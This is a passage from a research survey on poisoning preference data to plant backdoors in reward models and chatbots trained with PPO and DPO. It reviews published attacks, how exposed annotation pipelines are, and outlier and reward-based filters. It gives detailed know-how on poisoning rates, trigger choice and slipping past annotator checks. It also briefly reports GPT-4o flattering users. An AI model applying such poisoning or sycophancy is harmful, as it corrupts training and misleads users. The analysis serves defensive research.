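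The test would miss BadReward for a different reason. If the user already asks for fruit, the trigger is present both before and after the tester adds a string. The reward model favours strawberries in both versions, so the margin hardly changes and the model looks stable. Adding "fruit" to a prompt about cars would not help either, because it changes the request and may rightly change the ranking.

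Although "fruit" is a common word, an ordinary accuracy test would contain few pairs that could reveal the preference for strawberries. If one prompt in 100 asks for fruit, and exactly one of the two pictures shows strawberries in a fifth of those pairs, a test set of 2,200 pairs would include about four such pairs. Even an unpoisoned model would choose the strawberries in about two of them.

A more suitable test would vary the property itself instead of inserting a string. For anger, the tester would collect many calm and angry versions of the same violent requests and compare the score margins between a refusal and a harmful answer. For strawberries, the tester would need fruit prompts, each with two equally good pictures, only one of which shows strawberries. Both tests also need an unpoisoned reward model for comparison. Without one, the tester can compare the scores with human judgements,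 as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, but this can only show that a preference is wrong, not whether anyone planted it.

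## Full training runs: when the backdoor reaches the trained model

Chatbot users interact with the policy, which does not always learn the backdoor in the reward model it was trained against. Rando and Tramèr reversed most of their reward model's rankings under the trigger by poisoning 0.5% of the preference pairs, but they had to poison 5% before a chatbot trained with PPO answered differently when the trigger was present.

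### Why an inverted reward model may not be enough

In reinforcement learning, the policy learns from the scores of its own answers and is never shown the attacker's preferred answer. A prompt-side backdoor in the reward model can therefore affect the policy only on prompts that contain the trigger. If the developer took the reinforcement learning prompts from a clean source, the backdoor would never activate. Rando and Tramèr assume that the developer reuses the prompts from the preference data, including the poisoned ones. One pass through their data then contains 212 triggered prompts at 0.5% poisoning and about 2,130 at 5%.

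The policy must also write the bad answer sometimes, or the reward model has nothing to reward. Suppose that on a triggered prompt the policy gives a harmful answer with probability p and otherwise refuses, and that the poisoned reward model scores the harmful answer d points above the refusal. The expected score is then the refusal's score plus p × d. If p = σ(z), where z is a number that training can adjust, the slope of the expected score in z is

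d × p × (1 − p)

At p = 50% the slope is 0.25d. At p = 1% it is about 25 times smaller, and at p = 0.01% about 2,500 times smaller. Sampling makes this worse. If p is 0.01% and the policy answers each of 2,130 triggered prompts once, there is an 81% chance that it never gives a harmful answer. The same problem probably affected the image model in the previous section, which almost never drew anime cats even though its reward model favoured them.

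The penalty for drift limits how far training can shift the policy, even when the policy samples enough harmful answers. Training multiplies the odds of the harmful answer by e^(d/β), according to the formula for the optimal policy given earlier. The table shows the result for d = 2.

| Harmful answers before training | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 99% |
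| 1% | 7% | 89% |
| 0.01% | 0.07% | 7% |

These are the best values training could reach, and a short run may fall well below them. The strength of the penalty also depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

A higher poisoning rate therefore helps the attacker by giving the policy more triggered prompts to learn from and by making the reward model's triggered margins more negative, as Rando and Tramèr's plots showed.

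### Rando and Tramèr's PPO runs

Rando and Tramèr trained chatbots with 7 and 13 billion parameters, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model for both sizes. Each chatbot answered 224 test prompts with and without the trigger. A reward model trained on clean data then scored the answers for harmlessness, with the trigger removed from the prompts so that only the answers could affect the result. The researchers compared the two distributions of scores without setting a cutoff for success, so they judged partly by eye the poisoning rate at which the backdoor "emerged".

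The two model sizes gave similar results. Triggered and untriggered scores separated at 5% poisoning and more clearly at 10%, while the average score on untriggered prompts stayed the same. However, that average does not measure usefulness. In the sample answers that Rando and Tramèr published, both models with 10% poisoning answered several untriggered prompts with only an ellipsis, which is harmless but useless. Rando and Tramèr acknowledge that their training could easily degenerate in this way, and an ordinary helpfulness test might have revealed a problem with these models.

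At 3% poisoning, one pass of PPO did not produce a backdoor. Two passes did, although the backdoor was weaker than the one at 5%. Two passes over about 1,280 triggered prompts expose the policy to the trigger about 2,560 times, more than the 2,130 times in a single pass at 5%. Rando and Tramèr conclude that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of triggered prompts used to train the policy. This is probably because the reward model reversed fewer rankings at 3% than at 5%, so the policy received a less consistent signal each time the trigger appeared.

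A rate of 3% was also enough when all the poisoned prompts concerned one topic, such as murder. The resulting backdoor worked well on that topic but carried over poorly to others. The reward model's fault extended to other kinds of harm, but the policy learned only part of it, because the trigger appeared only in training prompts about the chosen topic and the rest of the fault never affected the policy's scores.

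The shortage of triggered prompts and harmful samples explains the gap between the two stages better than Rando and Tramèr's suggestion that RLHF resists poisoning because it tolerates noisy human labels. That tolerance does not explain the gap, because the labels affect PPO only through the reward model, which had already failed at 0.5% poisoning.

The supervised fine-tuning data also contained the poisoned examples, so the policies had already been trained to imitate harmful answers to triggered prompts before PPO began. Fine-tuning alone, with 5% or 10% of the data poisoned, did not produce a backdoor that worked on new prompts.

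### Brands and long answers

Two early attacks, neither aimed at harmful answers, give a better idea of how a reward model's preferences pass to a policy. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a chatbot mention a named company, group or organisation in a positive or negative light. The attack used no trigger, so it planted a general bias instead of a backdoor. The researchers added poisoned pairs amounting to 1% of one preference dataset and 4.6% of another, and also poisoned the fine-tuning data.

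The experiments trained the policy with best-of-N instead of PPO. The policy writes several answers to each prompt (32 here), the reward model picks the highest-scoring one, and the policy learns to imitate it. After three rounds, the attack had succeeded in 18 of 24 combinations of name, sentiment and dataset, where success meant that the share of answers with the intended mention had grown to at least 10%. That share reached at least 95% in 10 of the 12 positive cases, but negative mentions were harder to plant.

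With best-of-N, the reward model can only choose among answers that the policy has written. The attack worked in every case where the fine-tuned model produced the intended mention in more than 5.3% of its samples. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 32 answers contains the mention is 82%, compared with 3% at a rate of 0.1%. Baumgärtner and colleagues infer that poisoning the reward model alone would probably work only for names that the clean policy already mentions often enough. They also had a clean reward model choose among the poisoned policy's answers, and it rarely picked one with the intended mention until most of the answers contained it.

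Wang, Wu and colleagues, in *On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, planted a backdoor in a PPO-trained model by changing only preference labels. Their method, RankPoison, flipped 5% of the harmlessness labels in a dataset of 330,000 pairs. The attack aimed to make LLaMA-7B give longer answers, which would cost more to generate, to questions beginning with "How". Fewer than a quarter of the prompts contained that word, so at least a fifth of the labels on those pairs were flipped. This share is large, as expected from the theory section for a common trigger. In the table, arrows run from clean models to poisoned ones.

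| Measure | "How" questions | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the reward model prefers the longer answer | 32.9% → 64.8% | 43.6% → 44.3% |
| Average length of the chatbot's answers, in tokens | 65 → 81 | 62 → 71 |
| Prompts on which the poisoned chatbot's answer is longer than the clean one's | 70.15% | 54.37% |

The reward model's new preference for length was almost entirely confined to "How" questions, but the chatbot's answers grew by 24% for these questions and by 14% for other prompts. The chatbot uses the same weights for both kinds of prompt, so a change learned on one can spread to the other. The trigger accounts for the gap of about 16 percentage points between 70.15% and 54.37%, and the rest of the effect is a general tendency to write more.

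The share of harmful answers to other prompts also rose, from 8.5% to 14.3%, although the reward model's accuracy on untriggered pairs had not fallen. Testing the reward model alone would not have revealed either side effect.

### Poisoning two stages at once

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, poisoned supervised fine-tuning and preference training separately and then together. They used Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The fine-tuning data had 24,500 examples, including 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. To poison an example, they added a fixed sentence to the request and replaced the refusal with a harmful answer.

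Poisoning 2% of the refusals (90 examples) was enough to make the fine-tuned models comply with more than 90% of triggered harmful requests, while they still refused nearly all untriggered ones. The researchers then trained the models with PPO or DPO on the same Anthropic harmlessness data that Rando and Tramèr had used. To test the final models, they added the trigger to 250 held-out harmful requests and read the answers. The attack success rate is the share of these requests that a model complied with.

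Clean preference training reduced the success rate to nearly zero in every model, with both PPO and DPO. The researchers had not added the trigger sentence to the clean preference data, so those pairs did little to train the models directly against the backdoor. Training probably strengthened refusals in general by changing weights that the models use for requests both with and without the trigger. Souly and colleagues saw a similar drop when they fine-tuned on 100,000 clean examples after the poisoned ones.

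Poisoning only the preference pairs used for the reward model and PPO also had almost no effect, even at a rate of 5%. When Sanderson and colleagues poisoned both stages, the attack succeeded in the three larger models, but it failed in the 1.7B model even with 10% of the preference pairs poisoned. This is thin evidence for the capacity threshold they describe, since only one model falls below it and three above.

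The paper also has a labelling problem, because a caption attributes the grid of PPO success rates to the 1.7B model, which is described in the text as entirely resistant. The main finding does not depend on this doubtful caption, since separate results for Llama-3 8B show the same pattern, with an effect only when both stages contain poisoned data.

Sanderson and colleagues' two-stage PPO runs do not establish their conclusion that clean preference training deactivates the backdoor without eliminating it, and that poisoned preference data can bring it back. Each run started from a fine-tuned model with a working backdoor, and the poisoned reward model rewarded the planted behaviour from the beginning. The reward model may only have kept PPO from removing the backdoor.

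Two further experiments support this reading. In one, the researchers ran clean DPO between the poisoned fine-tuning and the poisoned PPO. The backdoor was largely gone before PPO began, and PPO did not restore it. In the other, they used one trigger in fine-tuning, with 1% of the data poisoned, and a different trigger in the reward model's data, with 3% poisoned. After PPO, the fine-tuning trigger had no measurable effect on Llama's answers, and the reward model's trigger had almost none. So the poisoned reward model could preserve a response to its own trigger that the policy had already learned, but it did not create that response or restore it once lost.

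With DPO, poisoned preference pairs were effective on their own. The table gives the results for the 1.7B model. The example counts are estimates that assume training on all 42,537 pairs.

| Refusals poisoned in fine-tuning | Preference pairs poisoned in DPO | Poisoned examples in total | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | None | 180 | 0% |
| 2% | 0.5% | about 300 | 60.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | about 450 | 100% |
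| None | 1.5% | about 640 | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | about 850 | 100% |

Poisoning 0.5% plus 1% of the data used about 30% fewer poisoned examples than poisoning 1.5% in DPO alone, because the percentages refer to datasets of very different sizes. Sanderson and colleagues treat the two budgets as equal, so the difference strengthens their case for splitting the poison. They also describe 2% plus 0.5% as a larger budget that did worse, but it had fewer poisoned examples, so its lower success rate is not surprising.

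### Why the PPO results differ

At 5% poisoning, Rando and Tramèr produced a backdoor with PPO, while Sanderson and colleagues found almost no backdoor effect unless they had also poisoned the fine-tuning data. Both teams took their preference pairs from the same dataset and chose at random which ones to poison.

The simplest explanation is that Rando and Tramèr's attack combined poisoned fine-tuning data with a poisoned reward model. At a 5% poisoning rate, the policy had imitated about 2,130 harmful answers to triggered prompts before PPO began. This was not enough to create a general backdoor, but it may have raised the probability of a harmful answer from almost nothing to a few per cent, which PPO could then amplify. However, they state in a footnote that the attack also works with clean fine-tuning data, although their main experiments do not include such a run.

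If the footnote is right, the difference may come from how readily the starting models gave harmful answers without any poisoning. Sanderson and colleagues had trained theirs on thousands of explicit refusals, while Rando and Tramèr had used the preferred answers in the Anthropic data, each of which is only the less harmful of two. PPO with a clean reward model made the answers of Rando and Tramèr's chatbot considerably less harmful, so the starting model evidently still gave some harmful answers that a poisoned reward model could reinforce.

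The tests also differed. Rando and Tramèr's test prompts came from the same dataset as their PPO prompts. Sanderson and colleagues trained on that dataset but tested on harmful requests from their fine-tuning data, so the backdoor had to generalize to another style of request. They also counted only compliant answers, whereas Rando and Tramèr looked for any drop in the harmlessness score. This stricter standard cannot fully explain the different results, because Sanderson and colleagues also plotted harmlessness scores, and for Llama-3 8B the triggered and untriggered scores separated only when both stages contained poison.

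Training settings may also matter. Sanderson and colleagues ran PPO with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, and set the drift penalty at β = 0.3. Their trigger was an ordinary English sentence, while Rando and Tramèr's was an odd word. Sanderson and colleagues do not report the triggered accuracy of their poisoned reward models, so the attack may have failed in the reward model and not in the policy.

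The starting policy's behaviour seems the most likely cause, because it also fits the 5.3% threshold that Baumgärtner and colleagues observed. A direct test would repeat Rando and Tramèr's 5% run twice, once with clean fine-tuning data and once with poisoned data, keep everything else the same, and measure how often each starting model answers harmfully under the trigger. Until someone publishes that comparison, 5% is best read as the rate that worked when an attacker poisoned both stages.

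### DPO and the choice of pairs

DPO trains the policy on the answers in the dataset, so the policy does not have to write a harmful answer before training can reinforce it. This should make DPO easier to poison than PPO. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) report that it is easier, and that poisoning 0.5% of the data is enough to create a backdoor. They used the same Anthropic data and trained Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models with 7 billion parameters.

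The 0.5% figure applies only if the attacker selects the pairs using a model trained on clean data. The table shows GPT-4's harmfulness ratings, from 1 to 5, for Llama 2 7B's triggered answers. An epoch is one pass through the data.

| Poisoning rate | Random pairs, 2 epochs | Random pairs, 5 epochs | Selected pairs, 2 epochs | Selected pairs, 5 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.99 | 2.30 | 1.79 | 2.28 |
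| 0.5% | 1.99 | 2.26 | 2.09 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 1.98 | 2.20 | 2.50 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 2.45 | 3.43 | 4.18 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 2.93 | 3.98 | 4.32 |

When the poisoned pairs were chosen at random, the ratings hardly rose when less than 4% of the data was poisoned. With selected pairs making up 0.5% of the data, two epochs of training made little difference, and a clear effect took five. The best pairs to poison also depended on the model. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5% of pairs, and Llama 2 shared almost none with either, so an attacker who did not know which model the developer would train might do little better than by choosing pairs at random.

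Pathmanathan and colleagues did not run PPO themselves. They compared their DPO results with Rando and Tramèr's PPO results, which came from one epoch of training and a different test. When pairs were chosen at random, the two methods needed about the same poisoning rate (4% to 5% for DPO and 5% for PPO), so the comparison does not show that DPO is more vulnerable to poisoning in general. It does suggest that carefully choosing which pairs to poison helps an attacker more against DPO, since Rando and Tramèr found no consistent gain from selecting pairs when attacking the reward model.

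Sanderson and colleagues ran both methods and provide better evidence that DPO is easier to poison. Randomly poisoning 1.5% of the pairs gave 92.8% success with DPO, while poisoning 5% gave almost none with PPO when the fine-tuning data were clean. Even this comparison is not quite fair, because they trained all the weights for DPO and only low-rank matrices for PPO. Pathmanathan and colleagues used low-rank matrices for DPO, which may be why they needed to poison more pairs at random.

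They also found that a lower β made the backdoor stronger, as the formula for the optimal policy predicts. The attack was much harder without a trigger. To make Mistral harmful on ordinary prompts, they had to flip about 25% of the labels if they selected which pairs to flip, and about 50% if they flipped pairs at random. An attack on ordinary prompts has to outweigh the correctly labelled pairs, whereas an attack with a rare trigger mostly doesn't compete with them.

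### Twenty-two models compared

*POISONBENCH* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of DPO backdoors, covering 22 language models that had all gone through clean supervised fine-tuning. It tested two attacks, each triggered by a short, ordinary question at the end of the prompt. The first poisoned 3% of the preference pairs to make the model mention a brand, a politician or a political topic. Its success score is the rise in the share of answers with that mention, compared with a clean model. The second poisoned 5% of the pairs to make the answers worse, and its success score is the fall in the rating that an unpoisoned reward model gives them. The table averages each attack's scores over four targets.

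| Model | Parameters | Rise in mentions, in percentage points | Fall in quality rating, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B | 8.0 | 16.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B | 31.0 | 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 14B | 78.3 | 30.9 |
| Qwen2.5 | 32B | 54.0 | 33.5 |
| Llama 2 | 7B | 66.9 | 20.2 |
| Llama 2 | 13B | 12.0 | 24.0 |
| Yi-1.5 | 6B | 2.3 | 24.1 |
| Yi-1.5 | 9B | 0.7 | 26.9 |

Larger models were not reliably more resistant to the attacks. They were more vulnerable to planted mentions in some families and less vulnerable in others. In the attack on quality, average ratings fell more for larger models in all six families tested at more than one size, though this may be only because their ratings were higher to begin with.

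Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the share of answers with the planted mention rose roughly in a straight line. For mentions of Tesla by Llama-3 8B, with f the share of answers and r the poisoning rate, both written as fractions, they fitted

ln f = 143.37r − 7.41

Under the formula, each extra percentage point of poisoning multiplies the share by about 4.2. At 3% poisoning it gives 4.5%, close to the measured rise of 5.6 points. It implies little change at very low rates, since going from no poison to 0.1% raises the share by only 15% of its already tiny starting value. Fu and colleagues nevertheless take the relationship as a sign that even a tiny amount of poison can change a model substantially. This type of formula also cannot hold at high rates, because the version for Qwen1.5-14B gives an impossible share of 140% at 5%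 poisoning.

The trigger made a large difference. With the ordinary question as the trigger, the attack raised Llama-3 8B's mentions of Tesla by 5.6 points. With the word "please", which many honest users' prompts probably contain, it raised them by 6.7 points, and with Rando and Tramèr's odd word by 96.6. The main results therefore probably understate what an attacker could achieve with a rare trigger.

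In another experiment, the researchers added a year to every prompt. Clean pairs had 2022 or 2023, and the poisoned 3% had 2024 or 2025. After training, Llama-3 8B's helpfulness rating was about 63 for the clean years and about 27 for the poisoned ones. For years absent from the training data, the rating was 63 for 2020 and 2021, 28 for 2026, and 32 for 2027. The model had apparently learned a boundary between early and late years instead of the specific strings "2024" and "2025".

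Fu and colleagues relate this result to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training but differently in use. However, a rule about numbers is enough to explain their observations, and the experiment gives no evidence that the models distinguished training from use. It does show that a backdoor can respond to triggers that nobody put in the data.

### Preferring an answer without writing it

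In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (October 2026), two models that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning, Pythia and Qwen, learned a poisoned preference during DPO but seldom expressed it in their answers. Before DPO, Pythia gave the attacker's answer a higher probability than the alternative in 6.5% of the poisoned training pairs, and Qwen did so in 1.3%. One epoch of DPO raised both figures above 98%. On new prompts, the planted opinion appeared in 1% of each model's answers before DPO, and in 30% of Pythia's and 7% of Qwen's afterwards.

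An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that during training the log probability of the attacker's answer falls from −60 to −62, while that of the alternative falls from −50 to −70. The attacker's answer was behind by 10 and is now ahead by 8, so the pair counts as learned. But the model is about seven times less likely than before to write the attacker's answer, and some third answer has become more likely. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the attacker's answer directly. In the same paper's main experiments, which used other tasks and models, backdoors planted by fine-tuning succeeded 82% to 100% of the time at poisoning rates between 2% and 10%.

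Not every DPO attack fails to turn a learned preference into behaviour. Sanderson and colleagues reached 100% success by poisoning 2% of the pairs. Their attack required a smaller change, because a chatbot can already comply with a request or refuse it, and training only has to shift the balance between the two. The attack here had to produce an unrequested opinion about AI, which the model would rarely have written before. Its trigger was also a whole topic instead of a fixed sentence, which is probably harder to learn. Each model had only one run, so chance may explain part of the difference between Pythia and Qwen.

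### Rewards from automatic checks

For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the reward model with a program that checks the answer. Training then uses no preference labels, so an attacker cannot plant a backdoor by flipping them. But Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) report in *Backdoors in RLVR* that poisoned training data can still plant a backdoor in a model trained this way, even when the attacker leaves the checker unchanged.

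GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that can take its scores from a reward model, as it did in the BadReward experiments, though developers often pair it with automatic checks instead. Sanderson and colleagues left GRPO out of their experiments because, they argued, it uses no learned reward model and is therefore essentially robust to poisoned preferences. That is true only when the scores come from an automatic checker.

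## Observation of practice: how exposed preference data are

Every attack described so far assumes that someone can get false or misleading comparisons into the training data. Shen and colleagues, who reported high success rates, called this "a rather strong assumption." They wrote that most institutions select and guard their data carefully, but cited no evidence about any institution's practice.

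Rando and Tramèr concluded that one dishonest annotator could poison preference data collected the way Anthropic had collected the 2022 data used in their experiments. For each comparison, a single annotator chose the prompt and ranked the two answers, so that person could add a trigger and a false label without help. Harmful prompts would not look suspicious, because the dataset is meant to contain them. Rando and Tramèr expected the risk to grow if developers trained automatically on feedback from millions of unvetted chatbot users, but they conceded that the 5% poisoning rate their full attack needed might be impractical.

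Developers' own accounts provide a test of the two views, and the most useful detail in them is whether one person controls both the text and the label. As explained in the theory section, someone who can only flip labels has to use words that honest pairs already contain, while adding text without control of the labels leaves the result dependent on how other people judge it.

### Who supplies the prompt and who judges the answers

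Three reports from 2025 and 2026 describe the process in enough detail to check. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) explains how Meta trained the chatbot characters it runs on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model trained on the reactions of people using Meta's AI assistant. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents a public dataset of 40,476 comparisons from NVIDIA. (This is not the Wang who co-wrote RankPoison.) In each case, language models wrote the answers.

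| Data | Who supplies the prompt | Who judges the answers | Can one person control both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2022 comparisons | An annotator | The same annotator | Yes |
| Nie and colleagues, live chats | An annotator | The same annotator | Yes |
| Nie and colleagues, logged chats | Users and internal testers | An annotator | No |
| Han and colleagues | A user | The same user | Yes |
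| Wang and colleagues | Chatbot users, through two public collections | Three to five annotators | No |

At Meta, annotators chatted with a character and judged its answers after each turn, so the arrangement that worried Rando and Tramèr was still in use. These annotators were trained, and many worked for outside data vendors, so they were not anonymous members of the public. Nie and colleagues also checked for superficial patterns. They filtered pairs by differences in length and emoji count, and tracked whether particular phrases were more common in chosen than in rejected answers. This tracking could reveal a trigger phrase in the answers if it was on their list, but would miss a trigger in the prompt, because both answers share the same prompt.

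NVIDIA's procedure is much harder for one person to exploit. Annotators scored each pair on a scale from −3 (first answer much better) to +3 (second answer much better), with no zero. Wang and colleagues kept the three scores closest to one another and discarded the pair if those still differed by more than 2. They then averaged the three scores, rounded the result to a whole number, and excluded any pair that rounded to zero from reward-model training.

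One honest score among the three is enough to prevent a flip. Suppose the second answer is better and an honest annotator gives it +1, the weakest vote in its favour. If two attackers each give −1, the scores differ by exactly 2 and the pair stays in the dataset, but the average of −1/3 rounds to zero and the pair is useless for training. Any stronger false score makes the gap too large for the pair to be kept.

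If 5% of the annotators colluded and the pairs were distributed at random, the colluders would give at least three of the scores in about 0.01% of pairs with three annotators and 0.12% of pairs with five. In a dataset of this size, that is between 5 and 47 pairs, well below the 212 in Rando and Tramèr's smallest attack. The colluders would also need their trigger to appear in the prompts of those pairs, but they do not write the prompts.

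Corrupting a given share of the data also takes more people when the workforce is larger. More than 6,400 people worked on the NVIDIA data, so supplying 0.5% of the judgements would take about 32 average annotators even without the scoring rule. About 40 contractors worked on InstructGPT, so each supplied about 2.5% on average. One average contractor could have reached 0.5% by falsifying a fifth of their comparisons, but reaching 5% would have taken two who falsified everything.

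These safeguards do not protect the finished file. An employee of NVIDIA, or of Scale AI or Translated, which managed the annotators, could in principle change its labels. The dataset also excludes unsafe requests, so a developer who wants a chatbot to refuse them needs other data. Han and colleagues trained their safety reward model on adversarial prompts and harmful answers, which supports Rando and Tramèr's point that such material is normal in safety training.

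### Ratings from users

Users of Meta's assistant can leave a heart, called a Love Reaction, on a message. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict these hearts from 1 million examples. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one, so the researchers raised the share to 10% in the training data, which made a message with a heart about 110 times as likely to enter the dataset as one without. Someone who put a heart on every message would also leave as many hearts as an ordinary user who sent a thousand times as many messages. A rare signal therefore gives a few determined people a large influence unless the developer limits each person's contribution.

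Han and colleagues describe such feedback as "occasionally adversarial", yet they applied no major filtering and kept the adversarial examples. They had tried removing examples that taught the reward model to penalise proper refusals, but this helped only slightly, so they relied on a separate safety reward model to correct the bias during policy training.

That arrangement might not stop a backdoor. Each reward model scored answers to its own set of prompts, so the safety model would not have scored the answers to a triggered prompt in the user-feedback set. It could have counteracted the backdoor only indirectly, by changing those of the policy's weights that are used for both sets. The user-feedback model did influence the policy, since giving it more weight raised the rate of hearts by 28% in a live test. Nobody has tested whether a few hundred malicious reactions could plant a backdoor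 this way.

Nie and colleagues treated user reactions more cautiously because they found them noisy even after extensive filtering. Annotators' comparisons supplied the main reward, and predictions of user behaviour only helped to select examples for supervised fine-tuning. User feedback therefore widens access, as Rando and Tramèr expected, but how much depends on how the developer uses it.

### AI labels and reused datasets

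Some developers replace human judges with a language model. Wang and colleagues list two public datasets, UltraFeedback and Nectar, in which GPT-4 chose the preferred answers. Using a model removes the risk of dishonest annotators but makes every label depend on that model. A backdoored judge like those in Tong and colleagues' experiments could mislabel every pair that contains its trigger.

Other public collections, such as Skywork-Preference and INF-ORM-Preference, combine earlier datasets, some labelled by people and some by AI. Poisoned pairs in one source could spread to a collection whose makers had no contact with the original annotators. Anyone assessing such a collection has to check where each part came from, because careful work by the final publisher does not guarantee that its sources are sound.

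### Image models

Duan and colleagues surveyed 14 popular image models released since mid-2023 to see whether their attack was realistic. Developers report using RLHF for five of the models and do not report it for another five, and its use in the other four is unclear. Since August 2025, every model with a public technical report has used RLHF, and Duan and colleagues conclude that it has become standard. The evidence for this is weak because all five models with reported RLHF come from Chinese companies, while the four unclear ones come from Google, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs. The trend may partly reflect which companies publish their methods.

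They also examined five stages of the data pipeline:

- **Sourcing:** Developers obtain comparisons from large crowds of workers. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker's access to this workforce is a premise of their attack and "not a verifiable fact".
- **Annotation:** Platforms include questions with known answers and give each worker a trust score. The clean-label attack passes these checks because the workers are honest.
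- **AI judging:** Some developers use a model that reads images and text in place of human judges. Duan and colleagues did not test whether such a judge would prefer their altered pictures.
- **Reward modelling:** Developers often build on open encoders, which the clean-label attack depends on.
- **Filtering:** Developers select pairs with clear preferences, good text and varied content. The altered pairs can meet all of these criteria.

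Known-answer questions would also offer little protection against a worker who flips labels only when a trigger is present. Those questions would rarely contain the trigger, so the worker could answer them correctly and keep a high trust score.

The premise about access is harder to satisfy than it appears. In the dataset that Duan and colleagues used for training, 19 image models produced the pictures and people only judged them, so a worker on that project had no obvious way to submit an altered picture. An attacker would more plausibly publish a dataset and wait for a developer to download it, which fits Duan and colleagues' assumption that developers collect preference data from public internet sources.

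### How disagreement hides false labels

The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. If one of them had deliberately flipped 5% of their labels, that person's agreement with the others would have fallen to about 70.3%. Over 200 shared comparisons, the standard error is about three points, so the drop would probably go unnoticed. If honest annotators agreed 95% of the time, the same flips would lower agreement to 90.5%, a drop of more than twice the standard error of about 2.1 points.

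Recent data are not necessarily cleaner. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair in a sample of user conversations. They do not report how often all three agreed, but their results allow a rough estimate. A reward model not yet trained on these labels matched the annotators on 66.8% of unanimous pairs. On all pairs, it matched a randomly chosen annotator 59.0% of the time. If its accuracy on disputed pairs was 50%, the unanimous share was (59.0 − 50) / (66.8 − 50), or about 54%. The same calculation for their other models gives between 43% and 53%. If half of the pairs were unanimous and the rest split two to one, two annotators would agree about two thirds of the time.

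The same experiment shows why a developer might not pay for more than one annotator per pair. A reward model trained on one random label per pair reached 71.0% accuracy on unanimous test pairs, compared with 70.9% for a model trained only on unanimous pairs. Extra annotators made almost no difference to accuracy, although they are the main protection against a lone attacker. Nie and colleagues caution that their task was to judge how engaging an answer was, and that factual tasks may need stricter agreement.

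The NVIDIA dataset appears far more consistent, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to removing outlying scores and heavily disputed pairs, so the figure does not show how often the annotators originally agreed.

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) measures a different kind of disagreement in the public Anthropic dataset, between a reward model and the human labels it was trained on. In 26% of the dataset's 160,800 pairs, the trained model still gave the higher score to the answer that people had rejected. GPT-4 Turbo often agreed with the reward model on these pairs, and the paper attributes part of the disagreement to ambiguous examples.

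A reviewer would have to reread about 41,800 pairs to check every one where the label and the reward model disagree. If an attacker had flipped 0.5% of the labels, at most about 2% of these pairs would have a flipped label. There might be none, because a reward model trained on the poisoned labels could have learned to agree with them.

### Accidents and attacks

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a failure to which user ratings probably contributed. An April 2025 update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT made the model flatter users, reinforce their doubts and anger, and encourage impulsive actions. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept this behaviour in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025),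 the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI describes no attack, and user ratings can favour agreeable answers even when everyone rates honestly. Han and colleagues saw a similar accident when they gave predicted heart reactions too much weight and their model began to repeat affectionate goodbyes. Honest feedback pushes a reward model towards things that many users like, whereas an attacker can choose an unusual target and make the reward model favour it only when a trigger is present.

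The GPT-4o case shows that a distorted reward signal can pass a large developer's checks. Standard tests and a small trial with users looked good, and OpenAI launched the update even though some expert testers felt something was slightly off. The fault was obvious within two days of the full release because it affected ordinary conversations. A backdoor with a rare trigger would not affect ordinary conversations, so users would not notice it in this way.

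Evidence of deliberate poisoning outside research is harder to assess. Shen and colleagues, Rando and Tramèr, and Duan and colleagues all argue from how developers collect data rather than from a recorded attack on a developer. Rando and Tramèr publicly released poisoned reward models, but as a research benchmark. The models would have passed an ordinary accuracy test if they had been published without that label.

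An absence of public cases would be evidence against frequent successful attacks, but only weak evidence that there had been none. Outsiders cannot inspect private preference data, and a company that discovered a backdoor might not announce it. If each successful attack had a 5% chance of becoming public, there would be a 60% chance that outsiders had heard of none after ten attacks, and a chance below 1% after 100.

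## Defences that screen the data or change the training

Before a reward model is finished, a developer can defend against poisoned comparisons by removing suspicious pairs or by training in a way that limits their influence. Researchers have tried such defences on altered pictures, label flips without triggers, and backdoored chatbots and judges. None of these trials measured a text reward model's accuracy on triggered inputs with and without the defence, so they are only indirect evidence about backdoors like those of 2023.

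### How a filter scores a pair

An outlier filter uses a network to turn each pair, or just its chosen answer, into a list of numbers called an embedding, then looks for points that lie far from the rest. One common measure, Mahalanobis distance, is the distance from the average, with differences counting for more in directions where the data vary little. Another method, the isolation forest, repeatedly splits the data at random and treats a point as unusual if it takes only a few splits to separate it from the others. Both methods assume that poisoned pairs look different from clean ones.

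A reward-based filter uses a reward model trained on data the developer trusts. It flags pairs in which the chosen answer's score, or its margin over the rejected answer, is unusually low. Flipped labels should be detectable this way, because swapping the labels on a pair changes a margin of +2 to −2. But honest labels often disagree with a sound reward model's scores too. Suppose the trusted model agrees with 74% of honest labels and its margins follow a bell curve. If the developer sets the cutoff to flag 5% of honest pairs, the filter will catch only about 36% of the pairs an attacker flipped at random.

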